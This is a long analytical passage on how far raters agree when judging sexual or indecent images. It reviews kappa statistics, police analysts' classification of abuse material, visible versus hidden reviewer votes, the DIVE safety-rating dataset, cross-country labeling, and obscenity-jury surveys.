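*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* adds that the correction for chance unrealistically assumes that raters always guess. Two experts may both pass most images because they recognize that most are harmless, but kappa discounts this agreement as if it were chance. The criticism is fair in the case of the British pair, who presumably didn't guess on the 86% of files that neither flagged.

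The 92% is the relevant figure for how often two analysts would treat a random file from that case the same way. A defense lawyer who wants to know whether another analyst would have flagged the same picture needs the 42%. Kappa is a compromise between the two, and it is hard to interpret without at least one of them.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tests AI models as judges of other models' answers. It reports percentage agreement alongside kappa and alpha, which correct for chance agreement, because in some of its settings the judges nearly always answered "no", and the corrected scores could be low even when the judges usually agreed.

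Many researchers also describe the scores in words, using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, scores from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher scores are "almost perfect". *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these measures, recommends comparing scores with one another instead of reading them as absolute grades, because they vary with the number of raters, the balance of the categories and how the task is set up.

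### Five raters and one police case

The pair in the worked example was fairly typical of the British study. Each pair had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common, and kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.73.

| Pair | Images in common | Percentage agreement | Agreement on images either rater flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1,266 | 95% | 60% | 0.73 |
| Worked example | 1,774 | 92% | 42% | 0.55 |
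| Lowest | 1,815 | 87% | 31% | 0.39 |

The article reports that four pairs reached a kappa of 0.61, its threshold for acceptable agreement, but its table shows only three. The table probably contains a misprint, because it lists one pair's kappa as 0.56 when that pair's percentages imply about 0.68.

One rater seems to account for much of the variation between pairs. All four pairs that included this person scored 0.55 or less, and the other six pairs all scored at least 0.56. It isn't clear from the published figures whether this rater flagged more or fewer images than the others. All five raters agreed less often than pairs did. Of the 112 images that all five judged and at least one flagged, all five flagged 39 (35%).

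These figures probably understate how well specialists agree. Four of the five raters worked for the police but did not classify such images in their jobs, although one had done so before. The fifth was a researcher with more than eight years' experience in a national police unit.

A bigger problem is that the study can't separate disagreement about indecency from disagreement about age. An image is illegal under this law only if it shows someone under 18 and is indecent, and the raters recorded a single yes or no for both together. Two raters might agree that a picture would be indecent if its subject were 17, and disagree only about whether she is 17 or 19. The study counts this the same as a disagreement about whether an ordinary family photograph has a sexual focus.

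Later discussions with the four police employees suggest that both kinds were common. The researchers picked out 36 disputed images and 20 that everyone had flagged. More of the disputed images belonged to the least serious of the three legal categories (22 of 36, compared with 8 of 20), and fewer involved children who had not reached puberty (9 of 36, compared with 17 of 20).

### Specialists and selected images

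Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021), in *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, repeated the exercise with five forensic analysts who did this work daily. The head of their unit selected 100 files from closed cases to cover a range of ages and severity. Each analyst recorded whether a child was present, estimated the child's age and assigned the image to legal category A (the most serious), B or C.

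The analysts reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.91 on severity across the 99 files with complete data. This corresponds to percentage agreement of about 94%, only slightly more than the 92% in the worked example, so it doesn't show that specialists agree far better than the raters in the earlier study. The analysts used the three categories about equally often, so chance agreement was only about 34%, compared with 82% in the worked example. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes the general effect that kappa tends to be higher when raters use the categories more evenly.

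The selection also removed the hardest question, which is where to draw the line between indecent and not indecent. According to the published counts, every analyst put all 99 files in category A, B or C, so none of them judged any file to be legal. The 0.91 therefore measures only how far analysts agree about the seriousness of illegal images. Kloess and colleagues acknowledge that files from cases that ended in conviction are likely to lean toward clearly illegal material, and they call for a larger study with borderline images.

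The analysts agreed less about age. The researchers measured this with a different statistic, the intraclass correlation, which suits numbers better than categories. It was 0.63 when the analysts had to give the same age, and 0.73 when they only had to put the children in a similar order. For a typical image, the highest and lowest estimates were four to five years apart. Analysts normally have to decide only whether someone is under 18, and no estimate in this set was above 16, so these disagreements made no difference to whether an image was illegal. The study hardly tested ages near 18, where mistaking a 17-year-old for a 19-year-old would make a difference.

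At least one disagreement was probably a mistake. Four analysts put an image in category A and the fifth put it in C, but a researcher who looked at it again found little to justify the C.

### Hidden and visible votes

In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) tested whether reviewers agree more when they can see how colleagues voted, which the British studies had not done. A reviewer's mistake can spread to many companies because police forces and hotlines put confirmed files into shared databases as digital fingerprints. Online platforms use these fingerprints to find and remove copies, usually without anyone looking at the file again.

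The organizations that run these databases often require three reviewers to agree, but they differ on whether the reviewers should work independently. Of five that the researchers studied, one hid earlier votes from later reviewers, two showed them, one used both methods and one set no common procedure.

The experiment used 2,031 images and videos that one member of the Dutch National Police had already classified. Two colleagues who do this work daily classified them again as child sexual abuse material, as a separate illegal category involving animals, or as "other". They couldn't see anyone's vote for 1,000 of the items but could for the remaining 1,031. The police system counted some near-duplicates separately, so the results cover more than 2,031 entries.

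| | Votes hidden | Votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,140 | 1,373 |
| Percentage agreement | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Kappa, all entries | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, images only | 0.601 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, videos only | 0.812 | 0.829 |
| Agreement where either reviewer chose "other" | 47% | 66% |

The figures in the last row are calculated from the full counts in *Beyond Accuracy* (Rottier, 2025), the thesis behind the article. Most of this set was illegal and "other" was the rare answer, the reverse of the British set, but the pattern of agreement was much the same. When the votes were hidden, these specialists agreed on nearly nine in ten entries overall, but on fewer than half of those that either of them considered legal.

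The counts don't really support Rottier and colleagues' conclusion that videos offer clearer cues than images. Among the items reviewed with votes hidden, almost a quarter of the videos but hardly any of the images belonged to the animal category, which the reviewers found easy to recognize. Without that category, the reviewers agreed on 89% of both videos and images, and kappa falls to about 0.46 for videos while staying at 0.60 for images. Only 155 videos remain, too few to safely conclude that videos are harder. With votes visible, the reviewers agreed on 99% of videos and 97% of images, yet kappa was lower for videos because almost all of them were illegal, which is another instance of the kappa paradox.

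The article also reports that a third reviewer revealed disagreement in about 8% of cases. This figure comes from the visible condition, where all three votes were available. The three votes were unanimous on 1,257 of the 1,373 entries and split on the other 116, or 8.4%. (The article prints 126, apparently by mistake.) In 40 of these 116 cases, the two reviewers in the experiment disagreed with each other, so their votes alone would have revealed the disagreement. In the other 76, or 5.5% of all entries, they agreed with each other but not with the colleague who had voted first.

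At one point the article treats the 8% as a rate of false positives, meaning legal files wrongly marked as illegal. But a split vote doesn't show which reviewer was wrong, so the 8% could also include illegal files wrongly marked as legal.

### Accuracy or conformity?

A visible vote may prompt a reviewer to look again and notice something they had missed, or it may lead a tired or uncertain reviewer to copy the answer. Agreement rises either way, so we can't tell from the increase from 0.670 to 0.893 which happened. Rottier and colleagues make this point too, and warn against taking the gain at face value.

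Some of the gain may not come from showing reviewers the earlier votes, because the two conditions used different files and the researchers did not assign them at random. The reviewers put about 14% of entries in the troublesome "other" category when votes were hidden and 7% when they were visible. The files with visible votes may have been easier to classify, or seeing the votes may have led reviewers to choose another category for doubtful files.

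The reviewers also agreed slightly more often when Reviewer A voted last (98.0% of entries) than when Reviewer B did (96.2%), a difference that just reaches statistical significance. The researchers suggest that A may have been more easily influenced. But A and B voted last on different files, and the files on which A voted last may have been clearer.

The reviewers said they looked at colleagues' votes when in doubt, and gave more weight to people they knew and trusted. But one said, "if I can't defend that in court, I won't follow". The 76 cases in which both reviewers departed from the first vote give this some support, since in each case at least one of them must have been willing to contradict a colleague whose vote was available.

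To test whether visible votes improve accuracy, researchers need a correct answer that doesn't come from the voters. The Dutch experiment had none, because it defined the truth as whatever three reviewers agreed on. In England's breast cancer screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and further tests provide such an answer by showing whether a woman they call back has cancer.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.1 million women from 43 screening centers. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back, the second was more likely to agree if they could see that decision. Showing the second reader the first decision led to more callbacks, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. Of the women called back, 20.6% had cancer when the second reader could see the first decision and 22.1% when they could not. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias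 in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research which found that readers who worked independently called back more women and found more cancers. The two sources conflict on callbacks, but neither suggests that seeing a colleague's decision helps readers find cancer.

Mammograms are only an analogy. A similar test would be possible for age, at least where the police have identified the child and know the date of the picture. It is much harder to imagine one for indecency, because the nearest thing to a correct answer is a jury's verdict, which is another judgment of the same kind. Until there is better evidence, it seems safest to treat 0.670 as measuring how far the Dutch reviewers agree and 0.893 as measuring how far their procedure brings them together. Rottier and colleagues recommend three independent reviews for files that may become criminal evidence, and generally accept two for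 material that platforms will only remove.

The same problem arises when an AI model labels the material first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five people labeling texts were significantly more likely to agree unanimously when a model's suggestions were already filled in. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that people labeling videos agreed somewhat more when they saw the same AI suggestions, scoring 0.67 on a chance-corrected measure against 0.62 without them. According to the paper, this could reflect less random variation or a pull toward the model's answer. A high agreement score for a training dataset therefore means little unless its makers say whether the raters worked independently.

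### Why the analysts disagreed

The two Dutch reviewers went back over 49 of the disputed files and explained their choices. They mentioned known series 22 times, age 20 times, and pose, framing or intent 17 times. They mentioned accompanying text and the animal category less often. These counts are only a rough guide because the sample was not random. However, the British analysts gave many of the same reasons.

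Age is a question of fact, but a picture may not show enough to determine it. Analysts in both countries had the most trouble judging age with older teenagers, poor-quality files, and people from ethnic groups they saw less often in their work. More training might help a little, but Kloess and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors were no better than laypeople at telling whether sexually mature young women were adults.

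Context and framing are closer to what people usually dispute when they argue over "indecent". Nudity alone is not enough under the British guidelines, so analysts look for a sexual focus, which they often have to infer. They wanted to know who had taken a picture and why, but the file rarely shows this. Two people can notice the same features of a pose and disagree about whether someone arranged it for a sexual purpose, much as Diesel and the ASA disagreed about the handbag.

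Some disagreements arose because only one reviewer recognized a file as part of a known series. Under Dutch case law, an image that is unobjectionable on its own can be illegal as part of a series that includes unmistakably sexual images, so recognizing the series can change the label. The British analysts had to judge an image on its own if the rest of the set wasn't there, and one explained that this applied even when he recognized the image as part of an indecent set. A Dutch reviewer and a British one could therefore know the same things about a file and correctly label it differently.

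Working conditions matter too. One Dutch reviewer mentioned reviewing 120,000 images the previous day, which is more than four a second over an eight-hour shift, and assumed they had missed some illegal ones. In the first British study, a rater noticed that she was flagging more images than earlier and couldn't say why. "On different days," she said, "I might have felt a bit differently". None of the three studies had raters judge the same files twice under the same conditions, so they can't show how much of the disagreement between raters comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

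Finally, analysts differ in what they do when they are unsure. The British specialists learn to lean against flagging an image when in doubt, because they think a jury will probably share their doubts. The Dutch reviewers also tended to choose "other" when they weren't certain. The rater who noticed her own drift leaned towards flagging, because she worried that passing a borderline image would let down a possible victim. Two analysts can agree that someone in a picture is probably under 18 and still record different labels, if one flags an image at "probably" and the other only when there is no real doubt.

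## How far ordinary raters agree about sexual images

Ordinary people agree well about clear cases. To choose pictures for the psychology experiment in *Attention Bias and Recognition of Sexual Images*, researchers had 280 people online sort 365 photographs of men, women and couples into "sexual" and "non-sexual", with about 48 people judging each one. They kept 57 pictures as sexual, most of them showing couples having sex, and 97 as neutral. On average, 93% of raters had called the sexual pictures sexual, and 3% had called the neutral ones sexual. At those rates, two randomly chosen people would agree at least 87% of the time on the sexual pictures and 94% on the neutral ones. But the researchers had picked these pictures from the two ends of the range, and even then more than a third of raters thought one of the "sexual" pictures was not sexual.

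The best evidence on harder cases comes from DIVE, a dataset that a team at Google built to study how different people judge AI-generated images. Wang and colleagues' 637 raters and 1,000 images, including the image of the secretary on the table, come from DIVE. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe its design and ratings in *Whose View of Safety?*.

The team recruited its raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It aimed for equal numbers in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. The raters saw each image with the text prompt used to generate it. Each image received about 32 ratings on average, whereas Rastogi and colleagues say safety evaluations often have only three to five.

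Raters scored how harmful or offensive they found the image themselves, and how harmful or offensive they thought other people would find it. Both questions used a five-point scale from "not at all" (0) to "completely" (4), with "unsure" as a separate option. Raters were told to draw on their own values and experiences, which encouraged disagreement in a way that the police work did not.

The team classed 300 of the images as explicit, 250 as violent and 450 as biased. The explicit category is broad, with prompts that include "woman in maid outfit" and "Body art". In 115 of the 300 explicit images, neither the two classifiers the team tested nor most of the company's policy raters, who are trained to apply written safety rules, found anything unsafe.

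### What a reliability of 0.24 means

Across all 1,000 images, the raters' reliability was 0.24. The measure is presumably Krippendorff's alpha, since Rastogi and colleagues cite him for it. An alpha of 0.24 means the raters disagreed 76% as much as they would have if all the scores had been shuffled among the images. If we take the higher of each rater's two scores, about 15 of the 32 raters typically gave an image its most common score, just short of a majority.

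The figure would almost certainly be higher for ordinary content. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public competition to find harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. The person who submitted each image had called it unsafe, and five policy raters then judged it. The DIVE team deliberately favored images on which these six people disagreed.

| How many of the six called the image unsafe | Share of the original collection | Share of DIVE |
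|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the submitter) | 34% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 23% |
| 3 | 4% | 17% |
| 4 | 4% | 13% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 44% | 6% |

Images that everyone had called unsafe made up 44% of the original collection but only 6% of DIVE. Removing them lowers alpha even if people's opinions stay the same, because alpha compares the disagreement about each image with the differences between images, and the remaining images are more alike. The 0.24 figure also covers violent and biased images, and the published reliability tables don't list the 300 explicit ones separately, so it doesn't show how often people agree about sexual pictures.

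The selection was less extreme than it might sound, because more than a third of DIVE consists of images that only the submitter had called unsafe. The team wanted 50 images for most combinations of harm and topic, and there weren't enough with split ratings. Many of the images used to fill the gap may be quite harmless.

Low agreement between individuals is compatible with a stable average. If two raters' scores typically correlate at *r*, then the averages of two separate panels, each with *k* raters, should correlate at about

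*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.24, this gives 0.61 for panels of five and 0.91 for panels of 32. A second panel of 32 would therefore rank the images much as the first did, but a second panel of five would often rank them differently. These figures are only rough, because alpha is not exactly a correlation.

Researchers have found even more stable averages for pornography. *The standardization of a new Explicit Pornographic Picture Set (EPPS)* split its raters into two halves and compared the average scores each half gave the pictures. The averages for disgust and for moral acceptability correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, after a correction for the halves' smaller size. The set covers a wide range of sexual acts, which makes the pictures easier to rank. A stable average also doesn't mean that people agree, because an average of 2 out of 4 could come from raters who all answered 2 or from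 raters split evenly between 0 and 4.

### How much demographics explain

Women in DIVE gave higher harm scores than men. The probability that a random woman's score is higher than a random man's is 0.55 for harm to the rater and 0.52 for harm to others, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The largest ethnic difference was between Black and White raters, at 0.57 for harm to the rater and 0.53 for harm to others. Age made almost no difference overall, with a probability of 0.503 for the youngest raters against the oldest.

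These differences are statistically significant but small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a probability of 0.55 would correspond to a gap of a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, and gender would account for less than 1% of the variation in scores. The real scores are bunched at zero, so this conversion is approximate, but gender is unlikely to matter much even with a better one.

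Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels to see whether such gaps could change a verdict. They repeatedly drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, and marked the image unsafe for a panel if its average rating passed a threshold. They then counted the images that one group was likely to flag and the other to pass. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed. In the explicit category, that was at most 5% of the images. South Asian raters also flagged several explicit images that other raters passed, while age made no large difference in that category. Ethnicity made more difference in the bias category, where South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that others passed.

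DIVE provides only weak evidence that women and South Asians have a distinct view of sexual images. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the harm people saw to themselves and the harm they expected others to see was smaller for women than for men. When they removed the 350 images that were sexual or related to gender, this difference between men and women hardly changed, so it isn't specific to images of that kind. The "South Asian" group included people of Southeast Asian background, and all the raters lived in the United States or Britain.

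The stronger evidence against explaining the disagreement by demographics is how much of it remains within each group. Rastogi and colleagues calculated how well members of a group agreed with one another, and how well they agreed with people outside it:

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Men | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| White raters | 0.27 | 0.25 |
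| South Asian raters | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Black raters aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Latinx raters aged 44 and over | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| East Asian raters aged 44 and over | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Women agree with each other hardly more than they agree with men. Narrower groups sometimes agree more, and young Black raters were the most cohesive group in the published tables. But other narrow groups agreed less among themselves than with outsiders. Of the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity, only two, both of younger Black raters, were clearly more cohesive after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

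Rastogi and colleagues describe demographics as a crucial proxy for different viewpoints. That seems a fair reason to recruit a varied panel, since an all-White one would have missed some of the images that other raters considered biased. Demographics are a much less convincing explanation for why people disagree about a particular picture. Someone who knew a rater's age, gender and ethnicity would still be very bad at guessing their score.

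The people most upset by sexual images may also be missing from DIVE. Prolific offered the study only to people who had opted in to seeing harmful content, and raters could skip any image after reading its prompt. All the raters spoke fluent English and had at least some education beyond high school. A sample of the general public might well disagree more with one another.

### What raters meant by "sexual"

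Raters could add comments, and Wang and colleagues analyzed all 5,372 of them. The comments don't represent raters equally, because a third of raters wrote none and one in seven wrote more than 20 each. But they show that people who ticked the same box often meant different things by it.

The form had a box for "sexually explicit content" but none for "sexualized". The 19 people who objected to the picture of the secretary on the table for a sexual reason had to tick the first box, although their comments suggest that they meant something milder. One mentioned a provocative way of sitting, and another wrote that the picture "shows a kind of sexual appeal". A third objected to the stereotype that secretaries are women and are seen as sexual. This rater could reasonably have ticked the box for stereotypes instead, as 18 people did. Some of the apparent disagreement about this picture may therefore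 come from raters who noticed the same thing but ticked different boxes.

Other raters' objections were closer to disgust. One responded to a secretary's outfit with "eww", and another wrote, "secretaries don't wear this. Why is it sexual?!" The second rater was also making a separate complaint, that the picture is inaccurate. When a picture contained nudity as well as a stereotype or violence, raters often seemed to treat the nudity as the main problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that nudity is easier to identify than a stereotype, which is a matter of degree.

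The statistical link between purity and harm ratings is less certain than these examples. The researchers used GPT-4o to detect moral concerns in the comments, and it was poor at detecting purity. On a test set labeled by people, only 31% of the texts it marked as being about purity actually were, and it missed 80% of the texts that were. These errors could have created the link if GPT-4o tended to mark comments as being about purity whenever they mentioned nudity, though random errors would usually hide a link instead.

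Image quality also affected the ratings, even though the instructions didn't mention it. Image generators sometimes produced twisted faces or bodies that merged together. Some raters ignored these as technical faults, while others found them disturbing and counted them as harm. This source of disagreement should shrink as image generators improve.

Some raters judged the prompt as well as the image, though the instructions asked about the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." A rater who sees the prompt "woman in maid outfit" may guess at what the user wanted and rate the image more harshly than someone who sees only the image, so ratings made with and without the prompt aren't strictly comparable.

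Finally, many people flagged images on behalf of somebody else. Wang and colleagues found that 79% of raters gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, and 11% did the reverse. The gap was modest for most people, but about a quarter of raters scored harm to others more than half a point higher. The form didn't define "other people", so a DIVE rater could imagine friends, children or a religious grandparent. American jurors have a similar task when they estimate what an average person would find offensive, but they must at least think of a community under the law.

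It isn't clear whether raters agree more about harm to themselves or harm to others. The paper states that they were more consistent about harm to themselves, but its agreement scores are higher for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to themselves (0.568).

### Raters in different countries

DIVE can't show how much nationality matters, since its raters came from two fairly similar countries. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, though it uses text. Its sample is tweets from one day in September 2022, in eight languages and from four countries where English is widely used. Three native speakers labeled each tweet. For 300,000 of the tweets, they also recorded whether it contained adult content, defined as "sexually explicit, pornographic, or strongly suggestive material".

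Raw agreement on adult content was above 97% overall, mainly because almost no tweets contained any. Kappa, which corrects for this, averaged 0.71 across the languages and ranged from 0.56 for English to 0.92 for Turkish. That compares well with 0.47 for sorting the tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. The four countries varied more:

| Country | Kappa for adult content | Adult tweets counted in a sample of 30,000 |
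|---|---|---|
| India | 0.75 | 79 |
| United States | 0.66 | 96 |
| Kenya | 0.37 | 20 |
| Nigeria | 0.34 | 36 |

These figures don't show that Kenyans and Nigerians disagree more than Americans about what is sexual. Each team labeled tweets from its own country, and the Kenyan and Nigerian teams had so few adult tweets that a handful of different decisions could change their kappa considerably. The small number of adult tweets can't be the whole explanation, because the French raters reached a kappa of 0.64 with only 37. The Kenyan and Nigerian tweets may also have been harder to classify, since pornographic spam is easier to recognize than innuendo and the mix could easily differ between countries.

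The study also can't show whether an Indian and an American would give the same tweet the same label, because no tweet went to both teams. People in different countries differ on average in how revealing or appropriate they find the same photograph. To learn how much this adds to the disagreement among people in the same country, researchers would need to give one set of suggestive pictures to raters in several countries and report agreement within and between countries.

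### Asking the same person twice

People also don't always give the same answer twice. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 Americans labeled short texts twice, two weeks apart. Each of the four tasks used 50 texts that earlier raters had disagreed about. When judging whether a text was offensive, people repeated their own earlier answer 74.4% of the time and matched another person's 68.3% of the time.

So people contradicted their own earlier answers on 25.6% of the texts and disagreed with one another on 31.7%. If that is typical, roughly four-fifths of the disagreement between two people on such a text would remain even if they held identical opinions. The raters were all inconsistent to a similar degree, each agreeing with their own earlier answers between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time across the four tasks. They were inconsistent on non-moral questions too. Even on the most consistent task, which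 asked whether a word such as "it" refers to anything, people changed about a fifth of their answers.

The experiment was small and its texts were unusually hard, so people probably agree with themselves more often on typical material. There seems to be no comparable figure for sexual images. Few researchers measure how often raters agree with themselves. A search of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive for research on language and computing found 56 that reported it.

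Repeat ratings might separate differences of opinion from hard or unclear questions. To test this, two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They agreed little on the offensive-language texts (kappa 0.26), and their categories didn't predict which texts people would rate consistently. The experiment doesn't confirm the idea, though it may still be right.

Repeat ratings could still change how we interpret DIVE. A reliability of 0.24 could mean that its raters hold firm and very different views about what is harmful, or that many of them would score the same image differently next month. The dataset has no planned repeats, so we can't tell which is true. Its designers mixed five plainly harmless images into each batch to catch inattentive raters. Repeating five of the disputed images would take about as much work. However, the raters would need to come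 back after a week or two, because people who see an image twice in one session may remember their first answer.

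## How the wording of the question changes the verdict

Someone who wants a verdict on the Diesel ad can put at least four different questions to people.

| What the question is about | Example | Who answers questions like it |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own view | Is this ad acceptable to you? | People in opinion surveys |
| Other people's view | Would the average person here accept it? | American jurors in obscenity cases |
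| What is present (a factual question) | Is the clothing revealing? | Many raters who label training data |
| Whether it breaks a rule (a normative question) | Does this ad break the advertising code? | Regulators and policy raters |

Courts and AI developers sometimes use the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another, which can change the verdict. Courts expect a juror who knows her own view to know her neighbors' views too. A developer may train a model to spot revealing clothes and then use it to enforce a dress code.

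### Jurors' guesses about their neighbors

Under the *Miller* test, jurors have to say what the average person in their community would think. In a survey published in 1990, researchers asked a random sample of adults to apply their community's standards to explicit sexual material. People's own standards best predicted what they took the community's standards to be. An earlier survey, in a community in the American South, found little consistency between the two.

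These seemingly contradictory results can both be true. People's own views might be the best predictor available and still be a poor one. Or suppose everyone assumed that their neighbors were two points stricter than themselves on a ten-point scale. A researcher could then predict each person's estimate perfectly from their own view, although nobody's two answers would match.

The Southern survey also found that people's estimates of their community's standards varied with their sex, age, race, education and religiosity. This is awkward for the legal test because what a community thinks is a matter of fact, so residents who give different answers can't all be right. A jury with unusually many older or more religious members may start from a different estimate than another jury from the same community.

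Defense lawyers can't always find out what a juror initially thinks the community's standards are. In *Smith v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a trial judge could refuse to let the defense ask potential jurors how they understood those standards. The Court compared the question to asking them to define "reasonableness".

### A survey of the films in a real case

In 1990 the federal government prosecuted a Memphis theater company, Ellwest, over three pornographic films that showed consensual sex between adults. Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues tested whether people in the five counties around the court would find the films obscene (*Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence*, 1995). The company paid for the research through its lawyers, and one of them, Bradley Shafer, is a co-author of the paper.

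The researchers recruited people by dialing random phone numbers and paid $30 to each person who came in. They randomly assigned 75 people to watch one of the three charged films, 25 to watch violent clips from "slasher" movies and 23 to watch an ordinary film. Everyone answered questions before and after viewing. The table compares answers from people who saw a charged film with answers from a separate phone survey of 478 local people who only heard a description of such material.

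| Share who answered yes | Phone survey | Before viewing | After viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to you for adults to obtain and view it | 57% | 81% | 77% |
| Depictions acceptable to you | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| Tolerated in your community for adults to obtain and view it | 62% | 79% | 73% |
| Depictions tolerated in your community | 56% | 77% | 71% |
| Appeals to a shameful, unhealthy or morbid interest in sex you might have | 17% | 11% | 19% |
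| Appeals to such an interest your neighbor might have | 20% | 26% | 32% |

A clear majority of the viewers thought that the films met neither the patent-offensiveness nor the prurient-interest part of the *Miller* test. Linz and colleagues concluded that the law did not reflect what this community disapproved of.

The problem is that the viewers were self-selected. Of the 496 people who completed the recruitment interview, 242 declined to watch any film, 27 more dropped out when they heard that the film might be X-rated, and another 93 didn't show up. Only 123, about one in four, took part. They were less religious than the phone survey respondents (25% called themselves very religious, against 40%) and, as the table shows, far more accepting of pornography before they watched anything.

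The researchers tried to correct for this by estimating how the people who refused to watch any film would have answered. Under their mild and moderate assumptions about how different those people were, acceptance stayed above half. Under the most pessimistic assumption, it could have been anywhere from about 40% to 100%. The correction used background details such as age, education and cable subscriptions, but not religiosity or earlier opinions about pornography, which are the obvious reasons to refuse.

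The phone survey seems a simpler check because, although some people refused to take part, nobody had to agree to watch anything. In it, 52% found the depictions acceptable, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If seeing the films had lowered that figure by four points, as it did among the volunteers, the result would have been 48%. So the community may well have been evenly split, far from the three-to-one majority in the viewing rooms.

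The finding about prurient interest has a different weakness, which is that answering yes meant admitting to a shameful or morbid interest in sex, and few people will do that on a form. The researchers later asked viewers to imagine that the film also contained rape and bondage, and then that it contained actors under 18. Acceptance fell steeply at each step, so these volunteers weren't simply approving everything. Yet their answers about their own prurient interest hardly changed across the three versions, so that question probably measures what people will admit about themselves more than what they think of the film.

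Asking about a neighbor avoids the embarrassment, but 35% of people asked by phone said they didn't know. Another 20% said yes, so at most 45% said no.

### "Accept", "tolerate" and seeing for oneself

The Tennessee questionnaire asked people what they themselves found "acceptable" and what their community "tolerated". Linz and colleagues had asked the trial judge which term was the correct legal standard, and whether it applied to the individual or to the community, but got no clear direction. They couldn't fit every combination into the questionnaire, and they acknowledge that the two sets of answers aren't directly comparable. Many prosecutors considered acceptance the stricter standard and wanted jurors to hear that word, but a Texas appeals court consulted a dictionary and found the two words much the same.

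Whether people have seen the material can also affect their verdict. Federal judges had rejected an earlier telephone survey partly because asking whether nudity offends someone is "a far cry from showing the materials". This objection was fairly weak for the Memphis films. More than 85% of viewers said the film was what they had expected from the written description, and the small drop in acceptance wasn't statistically significant.

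The change was stronger for the slasher clips. Before viewing, 75% of that group found such violence acceptable, and afterwards 50% did. The published statistics imply that six people changed their minds, all from acceptable to unacceptable. The description had mentioned stabbings and beheadings, so they knew roughly what to expect. The group that saw the ordinary film showed no significant change, which suggests that answering the questions twice didn't cause the shift.

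The same team's similar study in Charlotte, North Carolina, published in 1991, used films and a magazine from criminal cases there. Fewer people in Charlotte thought the material appealed to a shameful interest in sex after seeing it than before. In Tennessee, the share who said it appealed to such an interest in themselves rose from 11% to 19%. Showing people the material is surely better than describing it, but we can't predict from these two studies which way the answers will move.

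People's own views also don't reliably predict their estimates of the community's. In Charlotte, far fewer people thought that the community tolerated the films than thought that they personally should be allowed to watch them. Linz and colleagues suggest that two years of publicized arrests and an obscenity trial that ended in guilty verdicts may have persuaded residents that their neighbors disapproved. If so, prosecutions help to create the standard that jurors then apply. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. In Tennessee the two figures were about equal, though the milder word "tolerated" could have hidden a gap. The Charlotte pattern was reversed for the slasher clips. After viewing them, 50% of people found the violence acceptable, while 83% thought that the community tolerated it.

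The slasher clips show most clearly how the question can decide the verdict. They couldn't be legally obscene, because obscenity requires sexual content. But a juror would have had an even chance of condemning them if she reported her own view, and would very probably have accepted them if she reported her neighbors'. DIVE's raters leaned the other way, since most expected images to harm other people more than themselves.

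Judges could let jurors see surveys like these and decide how much weight to give them. Levine and Chao (2026), in *The Empirical Double Standard*, compared published decisions in several areas of law and found that courts readily admit surveys in trademark and false-advertising disputes, sometimes even when the judge notices defects. In obscenity cases, some courts say they would consider a survey in principle, but they usually find a flaw and exclude it. Levine and Chao suspect that judges trust their own moral intuitions about crime and have none about trademarks, though published opinions can't really establish that. Still, the difference in treatment is hard to defend. The Tennessee survey has serious flaws, but without a survey twelve jurors have to guess, and the study of such guesses gives little reason to trust them more.

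### Facts and violations

Raters can also give one answer about what is in a picture and another about whether it breaks a rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes to test this: a dress code for an office or school, a school-meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartments and guidelines for online comments. An outfit violated the dress code if it involved high skin exposure, clothes with text or images on them, or short shorts or skirts.

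For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people judged each item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, raters said whether each of the three features was present, without being told about any code. The researchers then applied the code, counting a violation whenever a rater had said yes to at least one feature. In the normative condition, different raters read the code and said whether the item violated it, then marked which features were present.

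The factual answers produced more violations under all four codes, although logically both methods should give the same verdicts. The average difference was a little under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. These averages include some items for which the factual answers produced fewer violations. The typical gap for an outfit, in either direction, was about 10 points.

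A gap of eight points can reverse the majority label when raters are almost evenly split. If 54% of raters say that an outfit shows a lot of skin or has some other prohibited feature, perhaps only 46% of those who have read the dress code will say that the outfit violates it. The gap doesn't change the majority label for an outfit that nearly everyone would pass or nearly everyone would reject.

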